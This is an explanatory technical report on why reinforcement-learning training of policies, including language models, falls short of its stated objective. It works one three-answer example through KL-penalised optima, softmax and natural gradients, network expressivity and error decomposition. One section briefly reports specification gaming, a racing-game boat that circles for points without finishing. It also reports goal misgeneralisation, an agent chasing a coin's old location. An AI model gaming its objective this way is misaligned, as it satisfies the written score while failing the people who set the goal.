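# Optimising policies by gradient descent on network weights, and how far the result falls short of the stated objective

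## What it means to maximise an objective over policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use it to train programs that play games or control robots, and in the later stages of building language models, the neural networks that write text after learning from a large body of human writing. Papers usually state the aim of training as finding, of all possible ways of behaving, the one with the highest average score. In practice, the computer only changes the numbers inside one network a little at a time, in directions that seem, from recent samples, to improve the score, until the budget runs out or the engineers decide that the result is good enough.

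The gap between a trained policy and the maximum matters because some arguments about trained systems start from properties of the maximum. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They hold that this belief is found throughout machine learning, including in the common description of reinforcement learning as producing agents that maximise expected cumulative reward.

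### The terms, on one small example

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are pieces of text. Models write one word fragment at a time, but many training programs treat the whole answer as a single action, as Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (also called the RLHF Book). The example here does the same, with one question and three possible answers.

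| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the base model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The base model, or reference policy, π_0, is the model before reinforcement learning. The reward is the number that a scoring rule, a human rater or another model assigns to an answer. Answer C earns the highest reward, 1, but the base model gives it with a probability of only 0.01. The other two answers earn 0 and 0.5, and the base model gives them with probabilities 0.90 and 0.09. Its expected reward is the average of these rewards, weighted by probability: 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.055.

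The objective, J(π), is the number that training is supposed to maximise. In the simplest case it is the expected reward, averaged over all the questions in the training set; in a game, the reward is the total over a whole match. Here the base model, π_0, has J(π_0) = 0.055. The policy that always answers C has J = 1, the highest possible value, so it is the optimal policy, π\*. The suboptimality gap of a policy π is J(π\*) − J(π), which is 0.945 for the base model.

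A network produces one score, or logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Scores of 4.50, 2.20 and 0 exponentiate to about 90, 9 and 1, and dividing by 100 gives the base model's probabilities. The exponential of a finite score is never zero, so every option keeps some probability, and a softmax network can approach the always-C policy but cannot reach it.

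The network's parameters θ, also called weights, are its adjustable numbers, and π_θ is the policy they produce. Gradient ascent computes the slope of J with respect to each parameter, changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that increases J, and repeats. If the three scores are the parameters, one step of size 1 from the base model raises the expected reward from 0.055 to about 0.059.

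Many objectives also subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_0), averages over the new policy's answers, and forward KL, KL(π_0‖π), averages over the base model's. For the always-C policy, the reverse KL is log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, while the forward KL is infinite because the policy never gives the base model's other answers. Training from human feedback normally penalises the reverse KL, and the reference formula in the RLHF Book subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. This penalty changes the optimum from the always-C policy to the tilted distribution, which is a reweighted version of the base model.

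### A target and a procedure

*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, has a typical statement of the goal: maximise J(π) over π, where J is the expected reward and an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In the usual shorthand this is

π\* = argmax over π of J(π)

where "argmax" means the policy at which the maximum occurs. The program that trains the model repeats a different line:

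θ ← θ + η ĝ

Here η is the step size, ĝ is an estimate of the gradient of J, and the arrow means "replace the left side with the right side".

The argmax line defines π\* as the policy that maximises J, whether or not anyone knows how to find it. This definition doesn't involve a network, samples or a number of steps. The update line gives a procedure for changing the network's weights without referring to π\*. Even after a million updates, only a proof or a measurement can establish how close the resulting policy π_θ is to π\*. As Lambert explains, practitioners also never compute J exactly, but estimate it by averaging the rewards for a batch of answers drawn from the current policy.

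### Where the procedure can miss the target

The network may be unable to express the optimum. Suppose some architecture forced answers B and C always to have the same score. Its best policy would split its answers almost evenly between them and earn an expected reward just under 0.75, and no amount of training would recover the remaining 0.25. Real networks are far more flexible, but they still have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of situation and action. Jamieson, in *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, a 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, warns students that the policies such a network can express may not include an optimal one.

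Even when suitable weights exist, gradient ascent may not reach them. Training may end too soon. J is also not a concave function of the weights, so it can have several peaks and long, nearly flat regions. General theorems therefore guarantee only that gradient ascent reaches a point where the slope is close to zero, and Jamieson points out that the slope can be exponentially small at terrible policies. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6 and a softmax policy with two parameters. Some parameter settings bring the expected reward arbitrarily close to 9, but from certain starting points gradient ascent never approaches 9 at any step size. In the plotted run, gradient ascent settles on the action worth 8. The gradients were exact, so sampling error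 did not cause the failure.

In practice, programs estimate the gradient from a limited number of samples. If a program draws eight answers from the base model in the example, there is about a 92 per cent chance (0.99⁸) that none of them is C, so most batches of that size contain no direct evidence about the best answer. Lambert attributes the high variance of such estimates to the small number of samples, and adds that the variance is worse when rewards are sparse.

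The formula that the code differentiates may also differ from J. PPO and GRPO, two widely used training methods, both use a surrogate loss instead. Davis and Recht showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) that, when each answer is either right or wrong, several common recipes amount to gradient ascent on the average of h(p), where p is the probability of answering a question correctly and h is a function that depends on the recipe. Expected reward corresponds to h(p) = p. Rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct answers, comes close to h(p) = log p, and GRPO comes close to the arcsine of the square root of p.

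All of these functions increase with p, so they share one optimum for a network that could answer every question perfectly. Their optima differ when a network has to do worse on some questions to do better on others. Under the logarithm, a small gain in p on a question the model gets right 1 per cent of the time counts fifty times as much as an equal gain on one it gets right half the time, whereas expected reward weighs the two gains equally.

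J averages only over the situations that training supplies, so two policies that agree on all of those have the same J however much they differ elsewhere. Even a suboptimality gap of zero therefore does not determine how a policy behaves in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin which was in the same place in every training level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Google DeepMind (2022) calls such cases goal misgeneralisation and stresses that they can occur even when the specification is correct.

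### The standard split of error

Statistical learning theory has its own account of why a trained model falls short of the best one. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, considered a program that learns to predict outputs from n examples. They wrote E(f) for the expected error of a predictor f on fresh data and compared four predictors:

- f\*, the best predictor of any kind
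- f_F, the best one in the family that the model can express
- f_n, the member of the family with the lowest error on the training examples
- f̃_n, the one that the algorithm actually returns, having stopped once its training error is within some tolerance of the lowest

Averaged over possible training sets, the excess error is then a sum of three differences:

E(f̃_n) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)]

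These are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error, in that order.

Bottou and Bousquet argued for tolerating some optimisation error. Training error only approximates the error on new data, so minimising it very precisely wastes computation. When time is scarcer than data, a less precise method that processes more examples can reach a lower error on new data. In their analysis, which covers linear models with convex losses, methods that update on one random example at a time were the best at reaching a low error on new data within a fixed time, even though they were the worst at minimising training error.

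Maier and colleagues use the same split to argue that the Objective Satisfaction Assumption almost surely fails. They state that each of the three terms is at least zero and that a single nonzero term is enough to make the assumption fail. However, the optimisation term can be negative, because it compares two models on fresh data, where a run that stops early can do better than the exact minimiser of the training error. Estimation and optimisation errors can therefore offset each other. The conclusion still holds, because an exact cancellation would be a coincidence.

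*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by measuring optimisation error on the training data, where it cannot be negative. This gives an upper bound instead of an equation. Two of the three approaches it reviews leave out the training procedure by assuming that the optimisation error is zero. The third analyses the gradient steps, but only for a special architecture of parallel subnetworks.

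Bottou and Bousquet's split of error into approximation, estimation and optimisation only partly fits reinforcement learning. A network that cannot express π\* has approximation error, and gradient descent that stops short of the best weights adds optimisation error. Noise from small samples contributes to both estimation and optimisation error, because a bad batch shifts the weights and the shifted policy then generates the next batch. The split does not cover the error from a coded loss that differs from J, because Bottou and Bousquet assume that the algorithm minimises a sample version of the same loss they judge it by.

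Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, derived a counterpart for reinforcement learning. For natural policy gradient, a variant of gradient ascent that rescales each step, they bounded the suboptimality gap after T steps, up to constants, by

√( (κ ε_stat + D ε_approx) / (1 − γ)³ ) + 1 / ( (1 − γ) √T )

The two ε terms are the estimation and approximation errors in predicting how well actions will turn out. The last term shrinks with more steps. γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The factor κ depends on how well the training data cover the features the policy uses. D is the largest ratio, across states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often training starts from it. Ordinary prediction from a fixed source of data has no equivalent factor. Because of D, an error that looks negligible in the situations training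 covers can grow large if the optimal policy spends its time elsewhere.

### Two gaps

All of this takes the objective as given, but the objective may itself be wrong. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the objective they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). Maier and colleagues report that AI safety researchers call the gap between the first two outer misalignment and the gap between the last two inner misalignment.

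Rudner and Toner describe a boat in a racing video game that learned to circle a harbour collecting points instead of finishing the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the intended outcome. The boat was doing well by its written objective, and better optimisation would not have made it finish the race.

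Narrowing one of these gaps can widen the other. Suppose the raters in the three-answer example reward C because it sounds confident, but B is true. A policy that always answers C then has a suboptimality gap of zero and is wrong every time, while a policy that stalled at B has a gap of 0.5 and gives people what they wanted. This report is about the gap between J as written and the trained system, whether or not J was the right objective.

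## The optimum on paper

For some objectives, the optimal policy has an exact formula if the policy can assign any probabilities. Expected reward, expected log-likelihood, and expected reward minus a KL penalty are three such objectives, and they cover much of language model training. For the third, the suboptimality gap also measures how far a policy's probabilities are from the optimal ones.

### Expected reward and expected log-likelihood

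The expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), is an average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it falls below the highest reward if any probability is on a worse answer. The optimal policy therefore puts all its probability on the best answer, as the always-C policy does in the example. If several answers tie for best, any split among them is optimal.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this result distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They stress that neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the maximiser would write only the top-scoring text, which is a poor outcome for a model that people ask for stories or ideas.

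Expected log-likelihood is the usual objective for learning from human writing. It is the average of log π(y) over texts from a data distribution p, and it splits into two parts:

Σ p(y) log π(y) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − KL(p‖π)

The first part does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = p, so the optimum is the data distribution. If people had answered A, B and C in 90, 9 and 1 per cent of cases, the optimum would be (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), which is the base model in the example.

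In practice p is the training set, a finite list of texts. The exact maximiser would only reproduce those texts, in their observed proportions. A language model that did this would be useless for new writing, so some shortfall from the stated optimum is desirable here.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

The third objective subtracts β times the reverse KL divergence from the base model, where β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away:

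J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_0(y) )

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximising under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities sum to 1. For a single prompt the steps are:

1. Add λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to J, where λ is an unknown constant.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero: r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_0(y) ) − β + λ = 0.
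3. Solve for π(y), which gives π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) times exp(λ/β − 1).
4. Choose λ so that the probabilities sum to 1. The last factor is the same for every answer, so it must equal 1/Z, where Z is the sum of all the other products.

The result is the tilted distribution:

π\*(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

With β = 0.25 the example works out as follows.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
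|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| exp(r/β) | 1 | 7.389 | 54.598 | |
| Product | 0.900 | 0.665 | 0.546 | 2.111 |
| Optimal probability | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 1 |

The expected reward at this optimum is 0.416. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.917, which gives a penalty of 0.25 × 0.917 = 0.229, so the objective is 0.187. The highest-scoring answer, C, is the least likely of the three. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.151, so its objective is −0.151, lower than the base model's 0.055.

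### The gap as a distance

Taking logarithms in the formula for π\* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_0(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in J makes the base probabilities cancel, and for any policy π

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The KL term is zero at π\* and positive everywhere else. This confirms that π\* is the unique maximum, whereas setting derivatives to zero had produced only a candidate. The maximum value is J(π\*) = β log Z, and subtracting the two expressions gives the identity

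J(π\*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π\*)

Han, Goyal and Ma prove the identity in this form, with an average over prompts on the right-hand side, in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026). Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues had used an equivalent equation in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) to show that raising the penalised reward and approaching the tilted distribution are the same task. They are the same task even for a network that cannot express π\*, because the identity holds for every policy.

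In the example, β log Z is 0.25 × 0.747 = 0.187, so the base model's gap is 0.187 − 0.055 = 0.132. Computing the gap as β KL(π_0‖π\*) gives the same result, 0.25 × 0.527 = 0.132. For the always-C policy, both calculations give 0.338.

A small gap in objective value implies that the policy is close to the optimum only if β is large enough. At β = 0.25, a gap of 0.01 means a KL divergence of 0.04, so the policy closely resembles the optimum. At β = 0.001, the same gap means a KL divergence of 10, so the policy's own answers are typically about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the optimum.

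### What the formula assumes

When J averages over many prompts, the derivation optimises the answer probabilities for each prompt x separately, with a separate normaliser Z(x). A network can't adjust each prompt's probabilities freely, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) therefore restricts the formula to policies flexible enough to count as arbitrary functions.

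Every useful answer also needs a non-zero probability under the base policy, because the formula multiplies that probability. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the KL divergence as infinite for any policy that gives probability to answers the base policy never produces, and applies the formula only to answers the base policy can produce. A softmax network gives every answer a non-zero probability, but the tilt can raise it only by a limited factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, that factor is at most e⁴, or about 55. A correct proof that the base model writes once in a billion attempts would still appear less than once in ten million attempts at the optimum.

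Z must be finite, and any upper limit on the reward guarantees that it is. Without a limit, the optimum may not exist. Suppose the reward is 1 per word and the base model stops after each word with probability one half. For any β below about 1.44, the factor exp(r/β) grows faster with length than the base probability shrinks. Z is then infinite, and J can rise without bound as the texts get longer.

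The formula also assumes a fixed reward. Zhou and colleagues study a setting where the reward changes, because a program imitates an expert while also learning a reward that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from its own. Their algorithm computes a new closed-form policy in every round, since each new reward has a different optimum. Their problem also has many steps, so the same formula applies at each step, with r replaced by the expected total of present and later rewards minus later penalties.

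Even when all these conditions hold, nobody can compute Z for a language model by adding up its terms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of only 20 fragments, and each would need a reward. Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's answers, so a program can estimate it from samples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this estimate also takes a lot of computation.

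Rare answers are the main difficulty, because they can dominate the average. At β = 0.1, Z in the example is about 235, of which C contributes 220. A batch of eight samples usually misses C, and the estimate then averages about 14.

Z cancels in the ratio between the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this cancellation to build direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers ranked by people.

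### The penalised objective as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the tilted distribution as a belief updated on evidence. In Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The base model is the prior, and the evidence is an imagined event in which the answer counts as optimal. The probability of this event grows exponentially with the reward.

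Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the construction needs rewards that are never above zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the optimal policy, so we can meet this requirement by subtracting 1 from every reward in the example. At β = 0.25, the event then has probability 0.018 for A, 0.135 for B and 1 for C. Multiplying these by the base probabilities and renormalising gives (0.426, 0.315, 0.259) again.

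On this reading, training on J is variational inference, which means fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior that is too hard to compute. Sampling can also target the same posterior. The simplest version that Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention is filtering, which discards unacceptable outputs of the base model. In the example, a program could leave the network's weights unchanged and keep each A with probability 0.018, each B with probability 0.135 and every C. The answers it kept would follow the tilted distribution exactly, but each one would require about 26 base-model samples.

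This view is useful in practice because it separates the choice of a target from the attempt to approximate it, and either can cause a bad result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a penalty makes models degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without maximising any reward perform about as well as penalised training.

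For the penalised objective, both descriptions have the same optimum and the same gap, so the algebra cannot settle that dispute. The figures 0.018 and 0.135 come from choosing to exponentiate the reward and from the value of β, not from any observation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their view gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

### When the optimum itself is narrow

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. It is tempting to blame the optimiser, especially since Korbak, Perez and Buckley credit the KL penalty with preserving the base model's diversity. How much diversity the optimum keeps, however, depends heavily on β:

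| β | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.094 |
| 0.25 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.416 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.968 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 0.9998 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that if the base model gives every answer a non-zero probability, so does the optimum. The proof is correct, but this guarantee is weak, because the optimum at β = 0.05 satisfies it and still answers C 9,996 times in 10,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful description, in which the expected-reward term pushes the policy towards a few answers and the penalty only opposes that push, with a strength that someone has to tune.

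GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the case in detail. They divide the formula for one answer by the formula for another, which removes Z:

log( π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) ) = log( π_0(y₁) / π_0(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

Suppose two answers have equal base probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the higher-reward answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at the optimum. A reward model's scores can easily differ by that much between two answers that a person would find equally good.

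When the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and β does not affect the ratio. This is normal in mathematics, where a checker typically gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. If B and C were both correct, the optimum would contain nine times as many Bs as Cs at every β. Two full-length solutions can differ in base probability by a far larger factor, and of the two, the optimum then contains almost only the more probable one.

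Switching to forward KL does not remove the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the common description of reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering" comes from restrictive families of distributions, such as a single bell curve, and need not hold for flexible ones. With a forward penalty, the optimum is β π_0(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example at β = 0.25, this gives about (0.224, 0.045, 0.731), which is more concentrated on C than the reverse-KL optimum. Equally rewarded answers again keep their base proportions.

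To test the argument, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving a single answer, in most cases 1, which the base model favoured. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they conclude that the objective causes diversity collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

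This experiment only partly supports that conclusion. Under the paper's own formula, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that produces only 1s has therefore overshot the optimum, unless the base model hardly ever produced a 2, and any run that settled on 2 moved in a direction inconsistent with the optimum. The gap identity shows why such drift lowers the objective so little. If the optimum were an even split, a policy that always answered 1 would have a gap of β log 2, or 0.0007 at β = 0.001. Sampling noise can easily outweigh an incentive that small.

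Equally rewarded answers therefore help to separate the two causes of lost variety. The optimum itself can eliminate lower-scoring answers, but a change in the proportions among equally rewarded answers must come from something else in training.

Changing the objective gives better evidence that it matters. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of each good answer by β times the logarithm of how much rarer it is, under the base model, than the most common good answer, which makes all good answers equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs of the number task gave 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, the average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 under a standard algorithm to 4.14 with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger gain is distinguishable from noise.

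## From free probabilities to network weights

In the formulas for the optimum, a policy can give any probability to any answer. Training can change the probabilities of π_θ only through the weights θ, so the map from weights to probabilities affects which policies training can reach and which path it takes.

The simplest map makes each probability its own parameter. A gradient step can then push a probability below zero or make the total differ from 1, so the program must move the result to the nearest valid distribution. In the example, one step of size 1, followed by this correction, takes the base model from (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to (0.40, 0.09, 0.51). Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, point out that the correction requires extra computation and is poorly suited to networks. A softmax avoids the correction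 because it turns any list of scores into valid probabilities. Much of the theory gives each answer to each prompt its own adjustable score, but in practice a network computes all the scores from one set of weights.

### The chain rule

The objective depends on the probabilities, the probabilities on the logits z, and the logits on the weights. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of these three links. For one prompt the steps are:

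1. J = Σ π_j r_j, so the slope of J with respect to π_j is r_j.
2. Raising z_i raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_j at the rate π_i π_j.
3. Multiplying and adding gives ∂J/∂z_i = π_i r_i − π_i Σ π_j r_j = π_i (r_i − J).
4. The program multiplies each ∂J/∂z_i by ∂z_i/∂θ, the slope of that logit with respect to the weights, and adds up the results over answers and prompts.

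The third line is the softmax gradient. It equals the answer's probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. For the base model, J = 0.055 and the three values are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Advantage | −0.055 | 0.445 | 0.945 |
| Softmax gradient | −0.0495 | 0.0401 | 0.0095 |

C has the largest advantage, but B's logit rises four times as fast because B is nine times as likely. If the logits are the parameters, a step of size 1 raises B from 0.090 to 0.098 and C from 0.0100 to only 0.0105.

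C keeps getting less likely relative to B for some time. After about 60 such steps the policy answers B 95 per cent of the time, and B is about 63 times as likely as C. By then the average reward is close to 0.5, so B has almost no advantage left, and C starts to become more likely relative to B. The two are equally likely after about 175 steps.

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) plotted a more severe case, with exact gradients and three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

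The factor π_i also affects answers with equal rewards. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied a softmax over fixed policies, which has the same equations as a softmax over answers. They proved that if two options tie for best and one starts out more likely, the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps growing for as long as worse options retain some probability. If B and C both earned 1 in the example, B would go from 9 times as likely as C to about 240 times as likely by the time A had fallen to 1 per cent.

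The KL-penalised optimum would keep the ratio at 9, so the parameterisation causes this loss of variety, not the objective. The loss can occur without sampling noise. It may have contributed to the collapse in GX-Chen and colleagues' number task, where most collapsed runs settled on the answer the base model already favoured, although those runs also had noise and a penalty.

### A concave objective becomes non-concave

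A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of whole answers, and subtracting a reverse KL penalty keeps it concave.

The objective J is no longer concave when a softmax turns logits into probabilities. Take two answers with rewards 0 and 1, and let z be the better answer's logit minus the other's, so that J = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). J is 0.0003 at z = −8 and 0.5 at z = 0. If J were concave, it would be at least the average of these, 0.25, at the midpoint z = −4, but it is only 0.018. Mei and colleagues note that adding a bonus for spread-out policies does not make the objective concave either.

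When a policy makes several decisions in a row, J need not be concave even in the probabilities, as Agarwal and colleagues show. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 only if two successive words are both right, and each is right with probability p. Then J = p², which is 0 at p = 0, 1 at p = 1 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, where a concave function would be at least 0.5. The same problem arises for a language model that writes one fragment at a time, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its fragments.

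The softmax also cannot represent a deterministic optimum, such as the always-C policy, with finite logits. For C to have a probability of 0.999, with A and B sharing the rest equally, its logit must exceed theirs by 7.6. Each further tenfold cut in the remaining probability adds 2.3 to that gap. With a KL penalty, the optimum has finite logits. At β = 0.25, adding 0, 2 and 4 to the base model's logits for A, B and C gives the tilted distribution exactly.

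### The natural gradient

Ordinary gradient ascent takes the direction in which J rises fastest for a given distance in the weights. That distance has no fixed meaning for behaviour, because the same change in a weight can transform one policy and leave another almost unchanged. The natural gradient measures distance by the KL divergence between the old and new policies. For a small change δ in the weights, this divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ, where

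F = average of ∇log π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)ᵀ over the policy's own answers

F is the Fisher information matrix, and the update is θ ← θ + η F⁻¹∇J. (Where F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse replaces it.)

For one prompt with free logits, the ordinary gradient equals F times the list of rewards. Multiplying by the inverse cancels F, so the natural step adds η r_i to each logit. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged, so this is equivalent to adding η times the advantage, which is −0.055, 0.445 and 0.945 for a step of size 1. C now gains on B from the first step. In problems with many steps, Agarwal and colleagues obtain the same rule with the advantage of each action in each state. The factor for how often the policy visits that state also cancels.

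In continuous time, the policy after a time t is

π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(t r(y))

which is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. Natural gradient ascent on expected reward alone, stopped at t = 4, therefore gives the exact optimum of the penalised objective at β = 0.25. In this one-question example, steps of finite size also land on the path.

Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different route. When both policies have reached an expected reward of 0.416, they compare as follows:

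| | A | B | C | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 1.44 |

The ordinary gradient has moved further from the base model for the same reward, and almost all of its gain comes from B.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show how the extra factor π_i slows adaptation. Their learner played a coin-matching game, with a third action that always lost, against an opponent who showed heads for the first 40 per cent of rounds and tails afterwards. By the time the opponent switched, the ordinary softmax gradient had made tails rare, so its logit recovered slowly. The learner's total shortfall against the best fixed action grew in proportion to the length of the game. With Hedge, an algorithm whose update matches the natural gradient here, the shortfall stayed constant.

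The exact natural gradient is impractical to compute for a large network because F has one row and one column per weight. With a billion weights, F would have 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues build on the result that F⁻¹∇J is, up to a constant, the solution of a regression that predicts each action's advantage from ∇log π_θ. A program can fit this regression to samples without forming F. Other methods solve the linear system Fx = ∇J iteratively or keep only a small block of F for each layer.

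Hennes and colleagues use a substitute that takes less computation and changes one line of code. They skip the softmax when computing the gradient, which removes the factor π_i, and backpropagate the result through the rest of the network as usual. This is a natural gradient step for the logits but an ordinary gradient step for the weights, so it no longer exactly matches the tilted distributions once answers share weights.

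### What a network can express

A language model usually computes its logits by multiplying a vector of a few thousand numbers by a fixed matrix with one row per word fragment. With a vector of 4,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, the possible lists of logits span at most 4,000 of the 100,000 dimensions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. Matching a tilted distribution requires a specific change to every logit. If those changes lie outside the available dimensions, no setting of the earlier layers will produce them exactly.

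A small example shows how this can exclude an optimum. In *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023) consider actions with two features each, and score each action by a weighted sum of its features. Four actions have the feature pairs (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (2, 0), and suitable weights can make any one of them dominate. If a fifth action with features (0, 0) is added, its score is always zero, and at least one of the others always scores zero or more. The fifth action's probability can never exceed about 21 per cent, even if it is the best action. In thousands of dimensions, few answers are likely to be limited in this way, so the bottleneck probably matters more for matching a full distribution than for favouring one answer.

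Shared features also change the natural gradient. In the version that these researchers study, each step adds the least-squares fit of the rewards to the scores, and the policy ends up at the action with the highest fitted score. They gave the four actions rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and assigned the same four feature pairs to them in three different ways:

| Fitted scores for the actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6 | Natural gradient ends at | Ordinary gradient ends at |
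|---|---|---|
| 4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4, −2, −1, 2 | 9 | 8 |
| −0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2 | 8 | 9 |

Neither method is better in all three cases. Where both succeeded, the plotted natural gradient run took 85 steps and the ordinary gradient run took 8.5 million, at the same step size.

The three fits have nearly the same approximation error, about 14, although no policy can fall short of the best action by more than 3. An error bound of the kind Agarwal and colleagues derived, which adds a multiple of the approximation error to the gap, is therefore too loose to be useful here. The natural gradient reaches the best action exactly when the fit ranks that action first, however poor the fit is otherwise.

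### A step on one prompt moves the others

All prompts share the same weights, so a step that raises the expected reward on one prompt can lower it on another. Suppose a network cannot distinguish a second question from the first and gives the same answer logits for both, but on the second question A earns 1 and the other answers earn 0. The step of size 1 that raised the expected reward on the first question from 0.055 to 0.059 lowers it on the second from 0.900 to 0.892.

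Most pairs of prompts are neither identical nor unrelated to a network. For a small step on prompt x, the effect on another prompt x′ is approximately

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ η S(x′) K(x′, x) g(x)

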